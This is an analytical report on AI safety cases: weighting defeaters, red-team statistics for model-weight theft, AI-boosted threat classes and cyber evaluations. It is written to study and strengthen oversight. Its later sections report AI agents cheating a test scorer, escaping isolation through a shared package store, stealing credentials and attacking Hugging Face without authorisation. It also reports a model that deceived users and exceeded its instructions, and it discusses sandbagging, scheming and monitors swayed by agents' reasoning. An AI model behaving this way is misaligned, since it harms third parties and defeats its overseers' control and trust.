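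In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues apply Assurance 2.0 to part of a hypothetical case for a frontier model, with the claim that the model poses no risk of harm from novel cyberattacks. They add steps between this claim and the evidence. The original template for the case lacked these steps, which Feakins and colleagues later criticized. Barrett and colleagues argue that if attackers used a new method, the developer would detect it within one day, revise its safety case within another five and take the model offline within one more. This would take at most seven days, and no past attack of a new type caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection.

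The argument faces two defeaters, or reasons to doubt it. First, new types of attack have gone undetected for many weeks. Second, managers under pressure to keep the model online may not follow the shutdown procedure, even though the developer has tested it successfully. Until the developer deals with both, the seven-day claim and the claim about cyberattacks are unsupported. The first defeater also weakens the figure for past damage, which leaves out losses from the weeks before detection.

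Barrett and colleagues think the doubt about detection would probably be sustained. To continue the exercise, they assume that the developer reduces it to a small worry about delays, which the developer wants to accept. Accepting it requires an estimate of the risk, but nobody has seen these attacks, so nobody can say how much damage they would do in an extra day or week. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that the surrounding systems could absorb the damage. The same problem with estimating risk seems to affect residual doubts about new technology in general, because developers may be unable to assess the doubts they most want to accept.

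This small part of the case has seven components that need probabilities. Multiplying invented values of between 60 and 90 per cent for each gives about 17 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim. To reach 95 per cent, every component would need about 99.3 per cent. The multiplication can be too pessimistic because it assumes that the components are independent and that the claim needs all of them. It also gives a more thorough case a lower result just because that case has more parts. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute figures and prefer to compare versions of a case. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and only one had a positive opinion.

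### Which doubt should a developer investigate first?

Assurance 2.0 requires developers to resolve every doubt, but not in any particular order. Barrett and colleagues would start with doubts that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that would force the widest changes to the system. They rank the rest with a score. With equal weights, it is

score = (probability that the doubt is sustained + gain in confidence if it is refuted) / effort.

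All three inputs run from 0 to 1. With invented values, the doubt about detection scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38, and the doubt about managers scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the developer should look at detection first.

Adding probability to impact is questionable, though. When two doubts each have an effort of 0.6, one that is 90 per cent likely to be right but has no impact on the conclusion scores 1.5, while one that is 20 per cent likely to be right and has an impact of 0.5 scores only 1.17, although it matters far more. Barrett and colleagues notice that probability dominates their example and recommend testing different weights. Multiplying probability by impact would avoid the problem more simply.

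To estimate how likely defeaters are to be sustained, they also asked 50 instances of the language model GPT-4o mini to play experts such as economists and policy analysts. The average estimate was 71 per cent for the doubt that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and 19 per cent for the doubt that a model may scheme and bypass its fine-tuning. Ten runs gave similar answers, so the estimates are reproducible, but copies of the same model can all make the same mistake.

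Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a doubt should raise confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. Either can be right. Suppose a reviewer already allows for ten independent flaws, each with a 1 per cent chance of being present. Confidence that there are none is about 90.4 per cent, and ruling one out raises it to about 91.4 per cent. If nobody had thought of that flaw, the earlier confidence was too high, and ruling the flaw out only justifies that earlier figure.

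They also want people other than the developers to look for doubts, since a team that writes a safety case wants it to succeed. Their plan starts with the team's own sessions, then brings in critics from elsewhere in the company and finally outsiders. In one of their examples, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and suggest that a separate team could write a "countercase", an argument that the main claim is false. That team would need only one strong defeater, just as an attacker needs only one vulnerability.

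### One contractor, four claims

Suppose the company with the cluster asks ten people with ordinary logins to try to copy its weights, each by their own method. Nine fail. The last, a contractor, copies 10% of the file without setting off the alarm, and stops only because he has reached the limit agreed for the test. His success has a different effect on each of four claims the company might have made.

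| Claim | Effect of the contractor's success |
|---|---|
| Nobody can steal the weights | Refuted |
| OC2 attackers are unlikely to steal them | Possibly still true, but with less evidence |
| OC3 attackers, including insiders, are unlikely to steal them | Weakened |
| Each attempt by an OC3 insider has at most a 1% chance of success | Weakened by an amount that depends on the other tests |

The claim "nobody can steal the weights" is false if even one person can, and the contractor could have stolen them. The company might object that a tenth of the file is useless. To defend the claim, it would have to show that something other than the rules of the test would have stopped him from taking the rest.

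The contractor is not an OC2 attacker, because an individual professional hacker starts without a login. But the company's case for stopping hackers may have relied partly on the alarm. Suppose a hacker has a 2 per cent chance of getting into the cluster, and the company believed the alarm would stop nine out of ten who did. The company would have put the risk of theft at 0.2 per cent. If the alarm does not work, the risk is 2 per cent, ten times what the company thought. Many people would still call that unlikely, so the claim may be true. The test result is an undermining defeater for the evidence about the alarm.

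The claim about OC3 attackers covers the contractor, since that category includes insiders. His success makes the claim less credible, but one success does not show that success is likely. Nobody can say how many successes would refute the claim, because it does not give a probability for "unlikely". A company that wants its claim to be hard to refute has a reason not to specify one.

### What ten tests can show

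The last claim includes a number, so a reviewer can calculate how well it fits the results. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^10. That is about 9.6 per cent if r is 1 per cent, and about 89 per cent if r is 20 per cent. Even if the company's claim of 1 per cent were exactly right, about one in ten such series of tests would include a break-in, so the contractor has not refuted the claim.

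The reviewer also knows that the other nine people failed. The chance of exactly one success is about 9.1 per cent at the lower rate and 27 per cent at the higher, so the result is roughly three times as likely if the true rate is 20 per cent. Suppose these are the only two possible rates and the reviewer began 90 per cent sure of the lower one. By Bayes' theorem, that confidence falls to about 75 per cent. It would have fallen to about 31 per cent if the contractor had been the only person to try. Because the failures change the estimate this much, the company has to record every attempt, not only the successful one.

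With one success in ten tests, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.3 to 45 per cent, which is too wide to be much use in assessing a claim of 1 per cent.

A company needs many more tests to support such a claim. If the rate is 1 per cent, the chance of no success in 300 attempts is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. So 300 failed attempts give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. If one attempt succeeds, the company needs about 473 attempts in total for the same bound. It cannot ignore the success and start counting again. Bloomfield and Rushby make this point about tests of nuclear systems, where "passed N tests" is almost meaningless because nearly any system will pass N tests eventually. They require N consecutive passes, with no failures outside that run.

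Repairing the alarm would be a legitimate reason to start again, but the earlier results would then concern a different system. Some may still be relevant, for example if the repair did not change the controls that stopped the other nine people, but the company has to argue that each result still applies.

### When the attacker does not behave like the tests

The bound from 300 tests also holds only if the tests resemble real attacks. For accidents, engineers can draw test conditions at random from the conditions of ordinary use (the operational profile), but no such profile exists for theft attempts.

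If there are 100 ways into the cluster and only one works, but works every time, testers who pick a way at random will succeed 1 per cent of the time. They have about a 5 per cent chance of making 300 attempts without finding it. A thief who studies the cluster and finds the open way first will succeed on the first attempt, so the testers' success rate is useless as an estimate of the thief's, even though it is correct for random attempts. More random tests would eventually find the open way, but they wouldn't make that estimate any better.

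In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) list several mistakes of this sort from published safety arguments and their work on drones. One is to conclude from two one-minute flights that a drone's battery will last for eight minutes. Another is to leave out turbulent winds when testing the maximum wind speed a drone can handle. The corresponding mistakes for the cluster would be to give testers three days when a criminal has three months, or to forbid the testers to bribe anyone.

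Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure they discuss is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where e is the evidence and c is the claim. A result near 1 is strong support, a result near 0 is worthless, and a negative result counts against the claim. Take "the rate is 1 per cent" as the claim and "the rate is 20 per cent" as the alternative. Ten failed attempts have a chance of about 90 per cent under the claim and 11 per cent under the alternative, which gives 0.79. But if the testers were so inept that they would fail 99 per cent of the time against a good defence and 97 per cent of the time against a bad one, the result is about 0.01. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting exact numbers into the formula. The comparison is useful without them, because it forces the company to ask what an incompetent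 red team would have reported.

### A safety case that rests on finding nothing

How badly a successful attack damages a safety case also depends on what else the case contains. Feakins and colleagues use aviation to explain what is wrong with arguing only that nobody has found a problem. Aircraft are safe to fly, they write, because of engineering decisions throughout their development and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Testing an engine with bird strikes is only one step in the argument that an aircraft is safe.

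If the company argued only that nobody had managed to copy the weights, the contractor's success leaves it with almost no argument. Suppose it had argued instead from its design: two people must approve any export, the hardware limits how fast data can leave, and the alarm reports large transfers. A reviewer could then ask which of these safeguards failed. If the contractor found a way to export files without approval but the speed limit still worked, the company would know what to repair and how long a thief would have needed to copy the weights.

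Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company has already decided. They think some critics see safety cases this way because of how AI researchers use them. One group of these critics complained that testing can stop once a developer has presented a compelling case. But in established safety engineering, review continues until the system goes out of use, so the company would have to reopen its case even if the contractor succeeded a year after release.

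The comparison with aviation has limits. The controls around the weights are ordinary engineering, and a company can explain why they should work. It can explain much less about why a learned model behaves as it does, so an argument about the model's behaviour has to rely more on tests and is more vulnerable to one bad result. Feakins and colleagues ask for better argument, but this does not remove the difficulty.

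### Can a company narrow the claim after a failure?

After the test, the company could change its third claim to "OC3 attackers, excluding contractors, are unlikely to steal the weights". The new claim may well be true, but the contractor can still log in. Suppose the company estimates the yearly risk of theft by outsiders at 2 per cent and, after the test, the risk of theft by insiders at 6 per cent. If the two risks are independent, the total risk is about 7.9 per cent. If all the dangerous insiders are contractors, excluding them cuts the stated risk to 2 per cent without making the weights safer.

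Weakening a claim is sometimes legitimate. Engineers grade some systems by safety integrity levels, from 1 (low) to 4 (high). Bloomfield and Rushby describe a developer who is 90 per cent confident that a system reaches level 3 and, with further work, might become 99 per cent confident that it is better than level 2. The weaker claim could be more useful if the system's use requires only level 2. Likewise, the company may claim less about its cluster if it also relies on the cluster for less.

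A fair test is to give the revised case, including the contractor's result, to a reviewer who has never seen the old version. The revision is legitimate if that reviewer would approve the system for the proposed use. For that, the case must define the attackers in a way that does not depend on who succeeded, account for the risk from everyone the claim leaves out, and provide evidence about the current system.

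| Revision | Legitimate? |
|---|---|
| The claim excludes contractors, who keep their logins | Only if another part of the case shows that the risk from them is tolerable |
| The claim excludes "anyone able to avoid the alarm" | No, because nobody could refute it |
| The company removes contractors' logins, repairs the alarm and repeats the tests | Yes, if the new results support the claim |
| The claim excludes contractors, and the company moves its dangerous models to another cluster | Yes, if stealing the remaining models would do little harm and the other cluster has its own case |

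In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders on the grounds that they were too few to change the risk much. This was the right kind of reason, but outsiders could not check it because they did not know how many people the exclusion covered.

A series of revisions to a safety case can be suspicious even if each one is reasonable. If a company narrows its security claim to exclude contractors after one failure, cleaners after the next and cloud technicians after a third, it evidently did not understand who could access its model weights. A reviewer can see this only if the company keeps a record of its old claims.

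### Keeping the old doubts on file

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend keeping resolved defeaters in the case as comments, so that later reviewers with the same worry can see how somebody answered it. They note that an old doubt may be hard to understand after the argument has changed, so the developers should write down what the problem was and how they solved it.

In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues propose a standard form for this. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, and grouped them under the questions who, what, when, where, why and how. A card for the contractor would describe the test, the people who ran it and their expertise, the version of the cluster, and the part that failed. It would record how serious the company considers the result and why, including its reasons if it dismisses the result. It would describe the repair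 and its limits, the remaining risk, and the events that would make the company reassess the result, such as a change of alarm software. The card also keeps the arguments between the people who raised the doubt and those who answered it, including the losing ones.

Such a card makes it harder to narrow a claim quietly, since the reviewer can compare the old scope with the new one. Gohar and colleagues ask for the exact component and conditions of a failure because people otherwise tend to ignore it or generalise too far from it. In the contractor's case, the company might say that his success has nothing to do with hackers, although they face the same broken alarm, and a critic might say it proves that hobbyists could steal the weights too.

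There is still little evidence that the cards help. Gohar and colleagues tried them in two case studies of cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as drones, and left user studies to future work. A company can also still give bad reasons when it fills in a card. Accurate cards create a further problem for security, because a thief could learn from one that the alarm does not work. The company can therefore show the card only to reviewers it trusts until it has repaired the alarm.

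## Do threat classes hold when AI strengthens the attacker or is the attacker?

A security claim can become false even if the company changes nothing and no test fails. Suppose a company shows in January that hobbyists are unlikely to steal its weights, and in June a new AI model lets hobbyists do what only professionals could do before. The evidence was sound in January but no longer supports the claim. A company can also overlook its own model as an attacker. A model that finds flaws in other people's software can find them in the company's network, where it already has access.

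### When weaker attackers catch up

How better AI tools affect a claim depends on how the company defined the threat class. If it defined the class by resources, such as "one person with $10,000 and several weeks", the same people stay in the class but can do more, so the weights are less likely to stay safe. If it defined the class by skill, such as "people who cannot exploit an undiscovered flaw", the claim stays true but covers fewer and fewer people. Readers are more likely to miss the second problem because the claim is still correct as written.

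RAND's operational capacity categories combine resources and skill. OC2, for example, is a broadly capable person with $10,000. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) also describes the attacker's tools. Its least skilled attacker has up to $1,000, several weeks and access to "commercial AI models". That phrase covered much weaker models in 2024 than it does now, so a company that copies the definition should say which models it means.

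### What the cyber tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. One of its tests is a set of self-contained hacking tasks. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. From a model's successes and failures, it calculates a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

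In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI can't tell whether progress has become permanently faster, partly because its tasks have become too easy. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time.

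AISI also lets models attack simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts in April. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, the improvement from three to six could be luck. Two models that each succeed 45 per cent of the time would differ by three or more successes in about 26 per cent of such comparisons. But the newer version also finished a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

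These networks were small and had no active defenders or defensive software. The models started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The results suggest that a neglected office network is at risk if a criminal already has a password to it, but they are much weaker evidence about the risk to an isolated cluster whose owner watches every large transfer.

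The tests probably understate the danger in one respect. AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per hacking task and 100 million per network. Performance on the networks was still improving at the limit, so an attacker who could pay for more computing could do better. A threat class should therefore include a computing budget as well as a cash budget, or at least state that the cash can buy computing.

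In July, AISI reported that two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap matters because developers cannot control how people use a downloaded model.

### An expiry date for the claim

A company could use such a trend to set an expiry date. Suppose the risk that hobbyists steal the weights starts at 0.1 per cent per month and doubles every d months. The chance that the weights are still safe after T months is then

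exp(−0.001 × (d / ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)).

If the company claims security at p = 0.95, the claim holds for about 51 months if the risk of theft never grows, 20 months if it doubles every eight months, and 15 months if it doubles every 4.7 months. Within about three months, AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time for task length from eight months to 4.7, which would have made the claim expire five months earlier. The example assumes that the risk of theft grows as fast as task length, which nobody has shown. A company would have to estimate how the two are related by attacking its own defences with successive models.

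Progress can also come in jumps, so the company should re-test after certain releases as well as on fixed dates. It should re-test when a leading model gets a new version, even under the same name, since AISI's two results for Mythos Preview came from different versions. It should also re-test when a downloadable model matches the best closed model it has tested against. If the gap between closed and downloadable models stays at four to seven months, the company has roughly that long to prepare for attackers who use such a downloadable model without safeguards. States, and anyone who steals a closed model, could have an equally capable model sooner.

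METR, a nonprofit that measures dangerous abilities in AI systems, finds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies typically promise to evaluate models during training, before deployment and after deployment. These evaluations track a company's own models. But a claim that its weights are secure can stop being true because of another company's model, so the company also needs to re-test its defences when a rival releases one.

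Re-testing only helps if the company can still act on the result, for example by repairing a weak login system. It can't recall a stolen copy of the weights. For the same reason, Goemans and colleagues think the safety case for a model with downloadable weights has to look further ahead from the start.

### Defenders have the models too

Better models also help the people who protect the weights. AISI has used leading models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that Anthropic began an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. It also reports the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is mildly reassuring, but it could be due to strong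 defences, safeguards on the model or attackers who are slow to adopt new tools. Only strong defences would support a claim about the security of the weights.

A developer gets its own model before any outside attacker does, which gives it time to find and repair flaws, but repairs can be slow. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* mentions that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, may need five years to build a national defence system that uses AI. A company can move faster than a country, but it depends on suppliers to fix their products.

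OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The security of the weights would then depend on whether the company can trust the models that guard them.

### Bounding the attacker by what it cannot do

A company can describe a human attacker by resources, skill and access. An AI model on the company's own computers has access from the start, and its aims are hard to establish, so the simplest way to limit the threat is to show that it lacks the skill. An inability argument says that the model could not do the harm even without any safeguards. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on such arguments, and their template sets one out for cyberattacks:

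1. **Divide the attacks.** Conventional attacks use known methods. Nobody can test for novel ones in advance, so the developer watches for them after release and prepares to withdraw the model.
2. **Pick the easiest danger.** In the template's example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The model must not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years' experience. If it can't do that, it probably can't do anything harder.
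3. **Pick stand-in tasks.** The developer uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the hacker has to find a hidden string in a target system. Experts or experiments establish how well the non-expert and the apprentice do without the model.
4. **Test the model at its best.** The developer gives it tools, tries many prompts and trains it on worked examples. The model passes as safe if it still scores below the apprentice.

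Goemans and colleagues list several defeaters. Developers have an incentive to choose tasks their model does badly on, and a state could train the model on secret data that the testers lack.

The template mainly concerns people who use AI for an attack, and it calls threats from AI acting alone "speculative". But the same evidence can limit the estimated risk from both. If a model fails to exploit a flaw when experts do everything they can to make it succeed, it is unlikely to exploit that flaw on its own initiative. This assumes that the model was not sandbagging, or failing on purpose. Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant to misuse and thought that the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of it. When the model itself is the possible attacker, the argument depends mostly on this assumption, because the model is taking the test that is meant to show it is safe.

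In cybersecurity, developers of the leading models of 2026 can no longer use low test scores to argue that their models are not dangerous. AISI found that Mythos Preview completed 73 per cent of its expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The template set its bar at apprentice level, two grades below expert. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, since real targets have defences that the exercises lack. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra might reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. At that threshold, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

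A developer can still make an inability argument for a weaker model or a narrower task. It could also try to show that a strong model cannot break into a particular well-defended system. AISI is building tests with active defenders, which would provide better evidence for this.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws, so it had reduced their safeguards and put them in an environment that was supposed to isolate them. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, which summarises the accounts of OpenAI and METR, about 1,200 agents made contact through an internal store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents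 had started by looking for ways to cheat the test's automatic scorer.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of AI agents "acting offensively without authorization". The agents also obtained secret keys and credentials inside OpenAI. This doesn't establish that they had a lasting plan against people, since they were pursuing a test score in a hacking exercise. But they went after targets nobody had assigned to them, which is enough for a threat model to count them as attackers. OpenAI's test treated them only as the subject being measured.

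RAND's scale has no clear place for the 1,200 agents. They outnumbered the 1,000 people in an OC5 operation, but they had no budget of their own and were not a thousand different specialists. They also started inside the company, as an OC3 insider does, and the SL5 draft classifies misaligned models as insider threats.

Other developers have had similar problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. During a routine AISI cyber test, Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that the target relies on. In simulations that AISI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra behaved this way more often than earlier OpenAI models.

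### Greenblatt's case against high assurance

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, was one of three contributors to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Early in 2025 he had argued that AI companies are unlikely to make "high-assurance" safety cases for AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He meant a thorough argument, open to audit, that the company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is below about 0.25 per cent. He put the chance of success below 20 per cent if companies build such AI within four years.

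His first reason is that a state could steal the weights and run the AI without safeguards. He therefore thinks a claim about criminals alone would not be enough, and that the case would need at least SL5, which he doubts any company can reach in that time without crippling its own work. He allows for exceptions if stealing the weights would be no cheaper or faster than training a similar model, or if the harm from theft would be tiny.

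The second reason is scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Greenblatt gives about a 15 per cent chance that the evidence will look good enough to lower his estimate of scheming to around 3 per cent. Even then, the company would need further evidence favouring safety by about 13 to 1 to lower it to 0.25 per cent. He also distinguishes an 80 per cent chance that an AI is safe from an 80 per cent chance of being able to show that it is, since an AI may be safe without the company having any way to know.

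Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work. On optimistic assumptions, Greenblatt estimates that they would add the equivalent of six years of research. But five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need a high-assurance case themselves, because they might sabotage the research.

He does not expect companies to stop if they cannot make the case. A pause could last many years, and a company that paused would no longer be among the leaders. He thinks a company that is clearly more responsible than its rivals often should not pause, since it could use its AI to reduce the risks that others create.

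One reply is that companies have made such commitments. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes Anthropic's 2025 policy, which called for an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to "acceptable levels". But "acceptable levels" doesn't specify a number, so Anthropic could meet this commitment with a much weaker argument than Greenblatt has in mind.

Companies have also been more willing to delay than Greenblatt's argument might suggest. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived users about its actions and exceeded its instructions, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This is weak evidence against Greenblatt, because he expected short delays and thought some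 companies would hold back if they caught a model misbehaving. The pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI did not require a safety case for 0.25 per cent before resuming.

His assumption about cooperation has held up less well. He wrote that basically no company was publicly expressing much interest in coordination, but Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a joint safety standards body by early 2027. In December 2026 OpenAI called for shared limits, with proof of adequate safeguards at each step, according to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If every leading company had to pause together, none would fall behind by pausing. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit lies or how a company would pass it.

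A less demanding safety case would argue only that the risk is below 5 per cent. Greenblatt thinks this is more feasible but would still likely require SL5. He expects such a case to have about the same effect as an ordinary risk analysis, and he worries about tests that would support a safety case if they went well but wouldn't change anyone's actions if they went badly. He seems too pessimistic about narrower claims, since a company that can show it is secure against crime syndicates has reduced a real risk, even if it cannot make the case he describes.

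### A safety case before training continues

If a model can attack other systems during its own tests, a safety case made at release comes too late. In its September guidelines, OpenAI asks for safety documentation before frontier training continues. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make this documentation as rigorous as that for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

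According to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the training run. They are accountable for the case and for the response to incidents, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected training stops automatically. OpenAI must also be able to trace where it has used a model's output, for example to train or grade other models, in case that model turns out to be misaligned.

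The automatic stop is useful because it doesn't depend on a manager's willingness to interrupt an expensive run, whereas the vetoes depend on employees who may want the run to go ahead. METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with access to the models and the training data. Its own investigation of the July attack fell short of this because OpenAI set the terms and limited it to one week of a two-month episode. Mowshowitz was not sure OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would be far better than current practice.

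### Eight layers and one common cause

If no single safeguard is reliable enough, a company can combine several. If the eight independent layers that RAND asks for at SL5 each fail 10 per cent of the time, all of them fail together with probability 10^−8. Now suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance of some event that defeats every layer at once, such as the theft of an account that controls them all. The total becomes

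0.01 + 0.99 × 10^−8 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent, which is a million times higher. With only three layers it would be about 1.1 per cent, so the other five layers achieve almost nothing. The company would gain much more by making the common cause less likely.

Tests of one layer at a time would not reveal the problem, because each layer fails about 10 per cent of the time in either situation. Tests of the whole system may miss it too. If the common cause is a stolen account, testers can simulate the theft. But if it is a tendency of the model to deceive its overseers, 300 runs of the same test still examine only one model, which either has the tendency or lacks it.

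The Hugging Face incident had a common cause of this sort. The agents exchanged messages through a package store, and a flaw in the same store had given them internet access in May. One shared service undermined the agents' isolation both from each other and from the outside world. OpenAI has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services.

An AI monitor can also share the weaknesses of the system it watches. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the agents' records. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. One of them, Hjalmar Wijk, said the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. If OpenAI's automated monitors have the same weakness, an agent's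 persuasive reasoning could get it past several of them.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, look for common causes among seven techniques for making AI systems safe. They consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- The technique costs more than developers will pay.
- AI abilities become extreme or increase suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
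- AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models apply what they learned in safety training in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
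| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers by written rules | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter how a model represents ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build an AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
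| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | 2 |

The first three are the easiest to use, but they share five conditions, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining those two, though nobody has yet built debate into a leading model.

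The counts are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. The researchers do not estimate how likely any condition is, and two techniques that share a condition may not always fail together. The paper is inconsistent about iterated amplification, which is listed in its table as free of deception and collusion, although both could occur according to its text. A developer can use the paper as a list of common causes to investigate, but it contains no figure that could go into a safety case.

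Dung and Mai also conclude that an unreliable technique can be more useful than a reliable one if it fails for different reasons. In the eight-layer example, adding a ninth layer that fails 1 per cent of the time but shares the common cause would leave the total risk at about 1 per cent. Adding one that fails 30 per cent of the time but is unaffected by the common cause would reduce the risk to about 0.3 per cent.
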